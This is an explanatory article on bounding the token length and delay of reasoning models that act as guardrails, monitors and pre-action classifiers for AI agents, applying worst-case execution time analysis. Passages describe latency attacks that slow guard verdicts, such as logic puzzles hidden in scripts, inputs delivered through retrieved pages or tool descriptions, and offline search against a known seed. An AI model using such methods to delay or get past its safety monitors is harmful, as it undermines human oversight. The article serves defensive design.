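# Bounding the worst-case inference compute of reasoning models in safety roles

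## Why reasoning models used for safety need a limit on compute

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. Companies now use reasoning models to check other AI systems. The model receives a user's message, a draft reply or a command that an AI agent is about to run, reasons about it in writing, and decides whether to allow it, block it or send it to a person for review.

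Every token of that reasoning takes computation and time, and the number of tokens varies a great deal from one check to the next. Anyone who can influence the text under review can also try to increase that number. An operator whose other software waits for the verdict therefore needs to know how much computation and time a single check can take, and whether that limit is guaranteed or only estimated. Engineers who write the software in engines and aircraft have asked the same question about ordinary programs for decades, and they call the quantity worst-case execution time (WCET). Their methods are the obvious ones to try on reasoning models, although some depend on assumptions that don't hold for these models.

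### How a reasoning model generates text

Inference, which means running a trained model on a request, has two phases. Prefill processes the input tokens, and the hardware can handle many of them in parallel because they are all available from the start. Decode then generates the output one token per step. In ordinary decoding, each step has to wait for the previous one because it depends on the token just generated. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) formally states the consequence that the output ends when the model samples a stop token, at a position unknown in advance.

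At each decode step, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The software also stores attention data for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing it at each step. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes each step as reading the whole cache and adding one new entry per layer of the model. Because the cache grows with every token, a long run uses more memory as well as more steps.

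One entry in the vocabulary is special. It is the end token, and generation stops when the draw lands on it. If *x*ₜ is the token drawn at step *t*, the length of the output is

*L* = min { *t* ≥ 1 : *x*ₜ = end token },

the number of the first step at which the end token comes up. Nothing in this definition makes *L* small, or even finite. Operators therefore also set a token limit, a maximum number of generated tokens, and the software cuts the run off there whether or not the model has reached an answer.

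Suppose a guard model receives 4,000 input tokens, can generate at most 8,192 tokens and must return its verdict within 60 seconds. The software can count the input tokens before processing starts, but the number of decoding steps can't be determined from that count. It may be a handful or all 8,192.

### Why nobody knows the length in advance

A small absolute change in the chance of stopping at each step can make very long outputs common instead of rare. Suppose the invented guard has the same chance of drawing the end token at every step, which is a simplification that real models don't satisfy. If that chance is 1 in 500, the average output is 500 tokens, and about one run in 13 million gets through 8,192 steps without stopping. If it is 1 in 5,000, about 19% of runs do.

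In a real model, the chance of generating the end token changes with the text. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a model writing a JSON object, a block of structured data between curly brackets. After the opening bracket, the end token is very unlikely until the model writes the closing one. Some continuations of a prompt lead into stretches like that and others avoid them, so the same prompt can produce short and very long outputs. The paper's experiment generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On average, the 90th percentile of a prompt's output lengths was 4.62 times the median, and the 99th percentile was 10.77 times the median.

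In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight commercial reasoning models on nine sets of tasks and found that repeated runs of a single query differed by up to 9.7 times in reasoning tokens. The difficulty of a question doesn't determine the length either. On one competition problem about lottery probabilities, GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 12,335, though both got the right answer by much the same method. An operator who rents a model may never see most of this text, and *The Price of Thinking* (2026) describes hidden reasoning tokens as a less legible source of variation in cost than the visible reply.

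Low variance in output length does not always mean that a model is well behaved. In a very small test, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, ran two models 20 times on each of nine prompts, three from each of three datasets, and measured how much the output lengths varied. Lengths often varied less on the reasoning prompts than on the chat prompts, partly because some reasoning prompts sent the models into loops that ran until the system's ceiling stopped them, and runs stopped at the ceiling all have the same length.

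Several groups have built programs that predict a model's output length from the prompt, to help schedule work on shared hardware. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) argues that any static estimate from the prompt alone becomes unreliable, because one prompt can lead to valid completions of widely differing length. Its method uses the model's internal states and revises the prediction as generation proceeds. This helps a scheduler, but it is much less useful to an operator who has to promise, when the request arrives, that the verdict will come in time.

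Always choosing the most probable token, instead of sampling at random, would not make the length of a run predictable. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute part of the variation to small numerical differences between runs. Even if runs were perfectly repeatable, nobody would know the length until the first run had finished.

### Safety roles and the critical path

A model is in a safety role when its verdict decides whether an input, output or action is allowed, blocked or sent for review. A guardrail screens user inputs and model outputs, a monitor follows an agent's actions over time, and a judge grades an output against a rule or policy. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies to the content, and output a conclusion. OpenAI uses a similar tool internally, and reported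 that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some of its launches.

Reasoning slows a guardrail even when nobody is attacking it. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) timed a reasoning guardrail and a non-reasoning one on the same 500 prompts and the same type of graphics processor. The reasoning guardrail took 0.664 seconds per prompt on average, and the non-reasoning one took 0.067. The slower time is well within the limit for a guard with a 60-second deadline, but it is an average over a fixed set of test prompts, and the deadline applies to each request separately.

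How much a slow check matters depends on whether anything waits for it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a service that reviews the reasoning and actions of agents, runs asynchronously, alongside the agent's work. According to the documentation, an action may be complete before the monitor finds a problem, and stopping the agent does not undo it. A slow monitor of this kind lets harm continue for longer, but it does not hold up the agent.

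Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a check that the rest of the system must wait for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that evaluates risky actions before they run, in place of a human who would click "approve". File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, while shell commands, web fetches and most other actions with a real downside go through it. The check is on the critical path, the chain of steps in which each must finish before the next can start. A model in this position is called a guard model. Such guards are in wide use. In August 2026, Anthropic made the check standard for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

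Anthropic's design keeps the compute for a typical check low by working in two stages. A fast filter outputs a single token, yes or no, and the model reasons at length about an action only if the filter flags it. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the reasoning stage reduced that to 0.4%. Most actions never reach the reasoning stage, but those that do can still take as long as it allows, so the design doesn't lower the maximum compute for a single check. An attacker who wants a slow check only has to make an action look suspicious enough to be flagged, which is not hard.

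Outsiders can get text into a guard model's input. A chatbot's guardrail processes whatever strangers type, and an agent's guard may process web pages, files and the output of other programs, any of which an attacker may have written. Anthropic limits this by removing tool outputs and the agent's own prose, which leaves the classifier with only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. This is mainly a defence against persuasion, but it also removes an easy place to hide material that provokes long reasoning. An attacker may still reach the classifier indirectly, because a hostile page can influence a command the agent writes, and the classifier receives that command.

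Some designers avoid written reasoning. The guard in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) does its intermediate work in a fixed number of internal vectors, chosen at deployment, and then outputs its labels. Its compute therefore depends on that number and not on the length of a written argument. The operator loses a rationale that people can check, although *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a related design that can reconstruct one on request. Applications that need the reasoning in words before the verdict still have to allow for its variable length.

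### Attacks that make a verdict late

Security researchers separate attacks on integrity from attacks on availability. An integrity attack causes a guard model to allow something it should have blocked. An availability attack delays the verdict or prevents it from arriving. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey availability attacks that work by increasing the amount of computation, which they call latency attacks.

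Such an attack may leave the model's answer unchanged, often by design, so an operator who watches only the guard's accuracy could miss that its verdicts arrive too late to use. Rate limits may also fail to catch it, because a latency attack can consist of one well-formed request of normal size that triggers a disproportionate amount of work inside the model, whereas a classic denial-of-service attack floods a server with traffic. Gu and colleagues compare latency attacks to older attacks in which a carefully chosen input makes a hash table or a text-matching routine run as slowly as possible.

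An attacker does not need to talk to the guard directly. The survey covers attacks that arrive through retrieved documents, the descriptions of an agent's tools, poisoned training data and corrupted model weights. Some attacks already target guardrails, and one set multiplied their token use by 13 to 63. If the system allows an action when the guard runs out of time, such an attack can let a harmful action through.

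### What engineers mean by worst-case execution time

At 6,000 revolutions per minute, a car engine turns once every 10 milliseconds. The engine controller has to read its sensors and calculate how much fuel to inject before the injection is due. A correct answer that arrives later is useless for that cycle. Its engineers therefore care about the program's longest running time and little about its average.

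Davis and Cucu-Grosjean (2019), in *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems*, define the WCET of a program as an upper bound on its execution time for any valid input and any initial state of the hardware, with the further condition that at least one run actually takes that long. It is the true maximum. Four families of methods try to find it or get close:

- Static analysis examines the code and a model of the hardware, without running the program, and computes an upper bound.
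- Measurement-based analysis runs the program many times on chosen inputs and hardware states and records the longest time.
- Hybrid analysis measures short pieces of the program and uses the structure of the code to combine them into an estimate for the whole.
- Probabilistic analysis replaces the single number with a distribution, the probabilistic WCET or pWCET, which bounds how often the execution time exceeds each value in a stated scenario of operation.

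No method can find an upper bound on the running time of every possible program, because it would then solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program ever stops. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues explain in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* that real-time engineers avoid this difficulty by writing only programs that are certain to end, with an explicit maximum on the number of times each loop can repeat. The decode phase of a language model is a loop whose exit depends on a random draw. A token limit gives that loop the explicit maximum that engineers would require in an engine controller.

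The same authors complain that the literature often confuses actual worst-case times with estimates of them. The longest observed time is usually below the true maximum, while a sound computed bound is at or above it. Only the computed bound supports a guarantee, which holds for every input and every run that its stated assumptions cover. A figure inferred from measurements is an estimate, and later runs may exceed it. Industry often adds a safety margin, such as 20%, to the longest observed time, but Davis and Cucu-Grosjean point out that the result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

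Suppose the invented guard's longest output in 10,000 test runs is 3,000 tokens. Adding 20% gives 3,600, but nothing in the model or the software prevents the next run from reaching 5,000. By contrast, the software stops every run at 8,192 tokens, provided that it works as intended and includes reasoning tokens in the count.

Gu and colleagues reserve "worst case" for a maximum that someone has proved or established by exhaustive search, because most of the studies they cover found inputs that use a lot of compute without showing that no input uses more. This rule also suits guard models. If an attack makes the invented guard generate 6,000 tokens, that is the longest run found so far and only a lower bound on the worst case.

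Unlike an engine controller, a guard model that samples its tokens may produce a different text, of a different length, each time it receives the same request. This difference affects all four families. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean deal mainly with programs that always give the same output for the same input, so that only the running time varies, depending on the state of the hardware. Wilhelm and colleagues observe that if engineers knew the worst input and starting state for such a program, they could easily find its worst-case running time by running it once and measuring. One run wouldn't be enough for a guard model that samples, because even on the input that can use the most compute, it might reach a verdict after 200 tokens.

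## Stating what the bound covers

The question "What is this guard model's maximum reasoning?" is too vague to answer. The maximum could be measured in tokens, arithmetic operations, time or money. It could apply to a single call to the model or to an afternoon of an agent's work, to every possible input or only the usual ones, and to every random draw or all but one in a million. Two engineers who settle these points differently can correctly report very different maxima for the same model.

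### The invented guard model

The invented guard model from the earlier examples checks shell commands before an AI agent runs them. Its input contains the operator's policy, the user's messages and the proposed command. The input is limited to 4,000 tokens, and the examples assume that it reaches this limit. The model samples its output and has no tools. It can generate at most 8,192 tokens, including both the reasoning and the verdict, and its 60-second time limit starts when the agent sends the request. The guard gets one call per verdict unless an example allows retries.

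### Choosing a quantity and a unit

Tokens are the easiest quantity to limit, because the software handles them one at a time and can stop after any of them. Arithmetic and running time don't increase in proportion to the token count. Each new token takes more arithmetic as the text before it gets longer. Running time also depends on the hardware and what else it is doing, and Gu and colleagues warn that extra computation may not increase the delay proportionally, because moving data through memory may take longer than the arithmetic.

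Monetary cost tracks token count even less closely. Chen and colleagues compared the total cost of pairs of models on the same tasks. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more, mainly because it wrote more reasoning. Cutting tokens can even raise the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tools' output made an agent 6.8% more expensive, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing. An operator with a deadline does best to state the bound in tokens and then convert it to seconds for particular hardware.

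The operator also has to say whether the bound covers a call, a verdict or a whole task. One call to the hypothetical guard generates at most 8,192 tokens. If the software retries once when a call ends without a verdict, one verdict can take 16,384 tokens, and both attempts have to fit into the same 60 seconds. An agent that proposes 50 commands during a task could make the guard generate up to 819,200 tokens. If nothing limits the number of commands, the guard's token use for the task has no maximum.

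A limit on generated tokens alone can miss most of the cost of running an agent. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models as agents four times each on 500 real programming problems. Most of the cost came from input tokens, because the agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. The agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as models that answered a coding question or chatted about code, and token use differed by up to 30 times between runs on the same problem.

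### Three claims about the maximum

What the bound means depends on the choices about inputs and randomness. Let *X* be the set of inputs the guard accepts, which here means every text of up to 4,000 tokens that could reach it. A seed is the number that sets the starting point of the software's random number generator. Let *L*(*x*, *r*) be the number of tokens the model generates on input *x* with seed *r*. For a token count *n* and an exceedance probability *p*, an operator might make any of three claims.

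The every-run claim is

*L*(*x*, *r*) ≤ *n* for every *x* in *X* and every *r*.

No input and no series of random draws makes the model generate more than *n* tokens.

The per-input claim allows exceptions, but they must be rare on every single input:

P(*L* > *n* | *x*) ≤ *p* for every *x* in *X*.

For any input, if the guard runs on it repeatedly with fresh random draws, at most a fraction *p* of the runs will exceed *n* tokens in the long run.

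The traffic claim averages over the inputs as well:

P(*L* > *n*) ≤ *p* when *x* follows a stated distribution *D*.

Here *D* describes the mix of requests that the operator expects, and the claim concerns a random request from that mix.

The every-run claim implies the per-input claim, since a run that can't exceed *n* tokens exceeds them with probability zero. The per-input claim in turn implies the traffic claim for every possible mix of requests from *X*. The overall chance is a weighted average of the chances for the individual inputs,

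P(*L* > *n*) = Σ *D*(*x*) · P(*L* > *n* | *x*),

and an average of numbers no larger than *p* is itself no larger than *p*. Neither implication works in reverse.

The traffic claim can hold while the per-input claim fails, as a small data set shows. Suppose the operator of the hypothetical guard is considering lowering the token limit to 6,000 and wants to know how often this would cut a check short. One week's log contains 2,000 requests, but only three distinct ones. One of the three is a script in which an attacker has hidden a logic puzzle.

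| Request | Times in the log | Chance that a run exceeds 6,000 tokens | Expected long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a temporary folder | 1,400 | 0.0001 | 0.14 |
| Install a package | 599 | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| Run the script with the puzzle | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Whole log | 2,000 | 0.00082 | 1.64 |

With *p* = 0.001, the traffic claim holds, because a random request from the log exceeds 6,000 tokens with probability 0.00082. The per-input claim fails, because the puzzle exceeds 6,000 tokens with probability 0.9. If the attacker sends the puzzle 2,000 times the following week, the operator should expect 1,800 long runs instead of one or two. The increase comes from the mix of requests, which the attacker controls, and not from any change in the model.

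So the traffic claim does not protect against someone who chooses *x*, while the every-run and per-input claims already cover the worst choice. Even under the per-input claim, an attacker can raise the chance of a long run by sending many requests. If *p* is 0.001, an attacker who sends 1,000 requests may have a 63% chance of at least one long run. The operator therefore has to account for the number of checks when choosing *p*. In real-time systems, according to Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, the exceedance probabilities of interest typically lie between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹⁵, and engineers derive them from the application's acceptable failure rate per hour.

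A log with one run per request can't support a per-input claim, because it contains no information about how another run of the same request would turn out. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) criticise most existing length predictors for learning from a single run of each prompt, as if a prompt had one true output length. When they ran two small non-reasoning models repeatedly with fixed settings, the longest output on six example prompts was two to four times the median.

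### Treating the seed as an input

Timing analysis mostly assumes that the same input always gives the same output, which isn't true of a guard model that samples its tokens. A simple fix is to count the seed *r* as part of the input, since the random number generator always produces the same draws from the same seed. If the pair (*x*, *r*) fully determines the text, the guard is a deterministic program, and its longest output is the maximum of *L* over all pairs. A tester who finds a long run can also repeat it exactly.

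In ordinary use, hardware can change a language model's output as well as its running time. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can change the last digits. That order may depend on how many requests the processor is handling together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can determine which one is chosen, and two runs on the same prompt then produce different text from that point on.

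In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much output length varies with hardware and batch size. They had the models always choose the most probable token, so the seed had no effect, and tested 12 combinations of processor type, number of graphics processors and batch size. For one small reasoning model on competition mathematics, the output length for the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens across the 12 combinations, which is more than the invented guard's whole token limit. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of a 16-bit format reduced this to zero on those problems, but it was still 139 and 263 tokens on two other sets of tasks.

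Serving software can remove much of this variation. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, part of the documentation of an open-source program for running language models, results repeat only with special settings, and even then only on the same hardware and the same version of the program. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes one such setting, still in beta, which makes the output independent of the other requests in the batch but may slow the program somewhat. With that setting on and a seed attached to each request, *L*(*x*, *r*) is a function of *x* and *r*. An operator who rents a model from a provider that accepts no seed can't state the every-run claim in terms of seeds and has to treat the output length on each input as a probability distribution, with rounding effects included in the randomness.

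The per-input claim assumes that the seed is random and independent of *x*. An operator who makes runs repeatable by sending the same seed with every request can break this assumption. An attacker who knows the seed and has a copy of the model and its software can try inputs in private until one runs long, and that input will then run long on the real guard every time. Using a fresh, secret seed for each call prevents this, and the operator can store the seeds in case someone needs to repeat a run.

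### Probabilistic worst-case execution time

The definition of the pWCET turns on which inputs can arrive and how often. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean define a scenario of operation as an infinitely repeating sequence of inputs and starting hardware states that represents a feasible way of running the program again and again. The pWCET distribution is the least upper bound on the program's execution-time distributions over every valid scenario. If *F*(*t*, *θ*) is the chance that a run in scenario *θ* takes longer than *t*, then the pWCET gives, for each *t*, the exceedance probability

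sup over all valid *θ* of *F*(*t*, *θ*),

where "sup" is the least upper bound, which in simple cases is just the largest value.

One of their examples is a program with two paths, running on hardware with random timing. The first path takes more than 30 time units with probability 0.1 and never takes more than 40. The second takes more than 30 with probability 0.05 and more than 40 with probability 0.01. The pWCET curve takes the larger probability at each time, which is 0.1 at 30 units and 0.01 at 40, so it matches neither path. Despite its name, the pWCET is not a distribution of the WCET, because the WCET is a single number.

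For a guard model, the pWCET depends on which scenarios count as valid. If somebody can send the same input forever, each input is its own scenario, and bounding the pWCET means making the per-input claim. In the log above, the pWCET at 6,000 tokens would then be 0.9. If the operator accepts only the logged mix as valid, it is 0.00082, and the result is a traffic claim. In another example, from Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, the slowest path runs only during a fault, at most 1% of the time, so its probability in the pWCET is 0.01. This is reasonable for faults whose frequency an engineer knows, but an attacker can send the slow input as often as the system accepts it. The question of which scenarios are valid also arises when engineers estimate the pWCET from test runs using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values.

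Averages also mislead when a request is retried. In the log above, two calls in a row on the same request both exceed 6,000 tokens about once in 2,500 requests. Squaring the single-call probability of 0.00082 would give about once in 1.5 million, which underestimates the rate by a factor of roughly 600. A request that has run long once is probably the puzzle, so it will probably run long again.

Bozhko, Marković and colleagues warn timing analysts against the same mistake in *What Really is pWCET?*. Their example is a program that cycles through four paths in order, so that any four consecutive runs take at least 92 time units in total. An analyst who treats the four runs as independent calculates a chance of about 25% that they finish within 90 units, when they never can. The usual definition of pWCET does not rule out this error, so they propose a stricter one. The analyst divides everything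 that could happen into cases, chosen so that run times are independent within each case, and the bound has to hold in every case. For a guard with fresh seeds and batch-independent output, the inputs themselves can serve as the cases, which gives the per-input claim again. If that claim holds with *p* = 0.001, the probability that two calls in a row both exceed the bound is at most one in a million, whatever the request.

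### What has to stay fixed

All three claims apply to one configuration of the guard. A new version of the model may reason at a different length and may split text into tokens differently. In tests for *Switchcraft* (2026), the same queries took about twice as many input tokens for Qwen-3.5-9B as for the GPT models, so a text that fills the hypothetical guard's 4,000 tokens might need 8,000 after a change of model.

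The claim should also state the sampler settings, including the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. It should state the reasoning settings even if the operator doesn't set them, because default values then apply. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 5, whose interface has separate fields for effort and for thinking. A request that omits both gets high effort and lets the model adapt how much it thinks. The claim should cover tools because each result adds text for the model to process and may start another round of reasoning. It should also name the hardware and serving software, even when the bound is in tokens, because Yuan and colleagues found that they can change the text the model generates.

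A complete claim for the invented guard might read: "For any input of up to 4,000 tokens, a single call generates more than 6,000 tokens with probability at most 0.001. This holds for this version of the model and this version of the serving software, on this hardware, at temperature 0.7 and high reasoning effort, without tools, and with a fresh secret seed for each call." An engineer could try to prove this claim or find an input that breaks it.

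## What can be proved from the program and the model

Davis and Cucu-Grosjean describe three steps in static analysis, which doesn't run the program. Control flow analysis finds which paths the program can take and how often each loop can repeat. Micro-architectural analysis uses a model of the processor to bound the time each piece of code can take. Path analysis combines these results to find the path that could take longest. Applied to the software that runs a guard model, these steps quickly give the token limit as a bound. Proving a tighter bound requires reasoning about the model's weights, which is much harder.

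### Loop bounds and the decode loop

Programs spend most of their time in loops, so control flow analysis largely consists of finding loop bounds. One tool in the survey by Wilhelm and colleagues looks for a loop counter, a variable that changes in the same direction on every pass through the loop, by an amount within known limits. If the tool also has the counter's start and end values, it can calculate the maximum number of passes. When a tool can't find a bound, the developer has to supply one.

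The number of generated tokens is an ideal loop counter for a guard model's decode loop because it starts at zero, rises by one per pass and stops at the token limit, which is 8,192 for the invented guard. A tool cannot derive a bound from the loop's other exit, the end token, because no variable in the program moves steadily towards that exit.

Without a token limit, the loop may still stop when it fills the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. A window of 128,000 tokens with an input of 4,000 leaves room for 124,000 generated tokens, about 15 times the invented guard's limit. Some software instead drops the oldest tokens when the window is full and keeps generating, so the loop has no bound.

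Path analysis usually relies on integer linear programming, a method for finding the whole numbers that make a total as large as possible while obeying a set of linear constraints. The numbers here are how often each piece of code runs. Let *a* be the highest possible cost of prefill and *b* the highest possible cost of one decode step, and let *u* and *w* be the number of times each runs. The analyst maximises

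*ua* + *wb*, subject to *u* = 1 and *w* ≤ 8,192,

and the answer is *a* + 8,192*b*. An engine controller has many branches and nested loops, and its analyst needs a solver to find the worst combination. A guard model's software repeats nearly the same code for every token, so its possible paths differ mainly in length. Finding *a* and *b* in seconds takes a model of the hardware, but in tokens the analysis is already complete.

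### Whether the true maximum is lower

For a guard that samples from its whole vocabulary, the token limit is the exact maximum number of tokens it can generate. At each step the model gives every token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. An exponential is never zero, so every token always has some chance of selection, as Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*. On any input, there is therefore some chance, perhaps tiny, that the guard draws something other than the end token at every step until it reaches the limit. In exact arithmetic, the every-run claim holds for 8,192 tokens and fails for any smaller number, so studying the weights cannot prove a tighter bound.

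Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, each input has only one run, and a lower maximum may well exist. To establish it, an analyst would have to prove from the weights that no input makes the model write more than, say, 6,000 tokens.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

Several theorems show that no general method can settle such questions for idealised models with unlimited room to write. The theorems compare transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite set of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape.

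*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that a transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine by generating *t* tokens. Each token can record one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved along the tape. To find the symbol at the current tape position, the transformer adds up the earlier moves and looks back for the last symbol written there. A transformer that has to answer without first writing out its reasoning can solve only a fairly small class of problems, so a guard that outputs a single yes or no doesn't raise the same difficulty.

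No algorithm can correctly determine, for every transformer and prompt, whether generation ever stops. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Given any Turing machine, one could build a transformer that simulates it and outputs the end token when the machine halts, and then apply the algorithm. Nor can an algorithm compute, for every transformer and prompt, a length by which generation must stop if it ever does, because with such a length, one could determine whether generation ever stops by generating that many tokens and checking for the end token.

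The proof by Merrill and Sabharwal uses simplified attention, modified normalisation, and arithmetic whose precision grows with the length of the text. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, instead keep both the number of weights and their precision fixed and let only the context window grow. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) constructs a single transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt, so no algorithm can determine which prompts make it run forever. This is closer to the operator's problem, because the guard's weights are fixed and other people write much of its input.

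Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, found a system prompt that makes a released Llama 4 model, with greedy decoding, correctly carry out all 1,857 rules of a system that can simulate any Turing machine. In each call, the model applies one rule, outputs one or two of the system's symbols and stops. The computation as a whole can run forever because software outside the model keeps calling it, moving along a string of text that may grow far longer than the context window. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a single call to Llama 4 can run forever.

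Even for idealised models, these theorems rule out only a method that works in every case, so particular models can still have provable bounds. If a model were designed so that the end token was the most probable at every step after the 500th, an analyst could prove that greedy decoding always stops by step 501. Real-time engineers write their loops to make such proofs possible, but nobody designs the weights of a reasoning model that way, and training does not guarantee that a proof exists.

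### Finite models and finite runs

Real models have finite context windows and finite precision, so the halting problem doesn't strictly apply to them. Suppose a greedy model chooses each token using only the last *s* tokens. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, at most *V*ˢ different texts can fill the window. A run that continues for more than *V*ˢ steps must have repeated one of them, and it will then loop forever. An analyst could therefore determine whether any run stops by waiting long enough, but the wait may be very long. Li and Wang prove that a transformer of fixed size with a window of length *s* can solve the same problems as a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to *s*. A machine with *s* bits of memory can count to 2ˢ before it halts, so a run that has lasted many times the length of the window may still stop.

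The invented guard can't run endlessly, because its software stops it at 8,192 tokens. A theorem about endless runs therefore doesn't prevent anyone from finding the output length for one input and one seed by running the guard once, provided the software makes runs repeatable.

Testing every input is possible only when the input comes from a short, closed list, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives about 10²⁰⁷⁰⁴ possible inputs of exactly 4,000 tokens, before counting seeds. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, studied a model that plans manufacturing steps and accepts only 7,840 different descriptions of a part. With greedy decoding, 7,840 repeatable runs would prove the length of that model's longest output. The same method could prove a maximum for a guard that only received commands from a fixed list of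 a few thousand, but most guards have to accept previously unseen text.

Algorithms can sometimes avoid testing every input, but here too the general results are discouraging. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given transformer produce a certain result. The problem is undecidable for some idealised transformers, and it becomes decidable but remains hard when the input length is limited. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that deciding whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case an algorithm may need memory exponential in the size of the problem. These are worst cases, and a particular guard might be easier to analyse. However, both papers deal with a model that processes a text once and gives an answer, whereas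 the length of a guard's reasoning depends on thousands of such passes, each using the output of the one before.

### A floor under the end token

A guard that samples from its whole vocabulary can always reach the token limit, but it may do so very rarely. The per-input claim, which allows rare long runs, may therefore hold with a bound below that limit. One way to prove this is to find a floor that the end token's probability can never fall below.

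Static analysis tools often compute the range of values a variable can take at each point in a program, and an analyst can do the same for logits. Many models normalise their internal vector just before computing the logits, which limits the vector's size. Each logit is the product of that vector and a fixed set of weights, so the analyst can calculate a number *B* such that every logit lies between −*B* and *B*, whatever the text.

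Let *V* be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *T* the temperature, by which the software divides the logits before applying softmax. The end token is least likely when its own logit is −*B* and every other logit is *B*. Its probability is then

ε = exp(−*B*/*T*) / [exp(−*B*/*T*) + (*V* − 1) exp(*B*/*T*)] = 1 / [1 + (*V* − 1) exp(2*B*/*T*)].

Whatever the model has written so far, the chance that it continues for another step is at most 1 − ε. To generate more than *n* tokens, it has to continue *n* times in a row, so for every input *x*

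P(*L* > *n* | *x*) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Welleck and colleagues use the same argument to show that a model will eventually stop, with probability 1, if its internal vector stays within fixed limits and the software samples from the model's full distribution.

For the invented guard, the formula gives a valid bound that is too large to be useful. With *B* = 20, *V* = 150,000 and *T* = 1, exp(40) is about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ and ε is about 3 × 10⁻²³. For the chance of a run longer than *n* tokens to be below one in a billion, *n* has to be about 7 × 10²³. Generating that many tokens at 100 per second would take about 230 trillion years. At the guard's own temperature of 0.7, *n* rises to about 2 × 10³¹.

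A more careful calculation of *B* would not make the bound useful. If *B* were zero, all 150,000 tokens would be equally likely at every step, and the end token would have a probability of 1 in 150,000. The one-in-a-billion bound would still be about 3.1 million tokens, and the model would get past 8,192 tokens about 95% of the time. The bound is so high because the proof assumes the least favourable logits at every step. A real model gives the end token a high probability once it has written its verdict, but the range of the logits gives no information about when that happens.

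Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues studied the same question for language models in general. They call a model tight if it stops with probability 1, and *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) proves that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. A model can fail to be tight even if the end token always has a positive probability. In one of their examples, which uses a different kind of network, that probability shrinks so fast that about 30% of runs never end.

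Tightness still gives an operator little to work with. Another of their examples is a tight model in which the end token has probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. The chance that a run gets past *n* tokens is

(1/2) × (2/3) × … × (*n*/(*n* + 1)) = 1/(*n* + 1).

The probability that a run is still going can fall to zero, so that every run ends with probability 1, but fall so slowly that the average length is infinite. A transformer can't sustain this slow fall forever, because the probability of its end token never drops below a fixed floor. But with a floor of 3 × 10⁻²³, it could sustain it for far longer than anyone would wait.

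### How sampling rules remove the floor

Most serving software can exclude unlikely tokens. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens at each step. Top-*p* sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold, such as 0.95. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable token. If the end token is excluded, its probability is exactly zero, and the floor no longer exists.

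Welleck and colleagues proved that a decoding method that excludes unlikely tokens can prevent a model from ever stopping. They constructed a network that always gives the end token the lowest probability. Sampling from its full vocabulary stops with probability 1, but any method that excludes the least likely token at each step runs forever.

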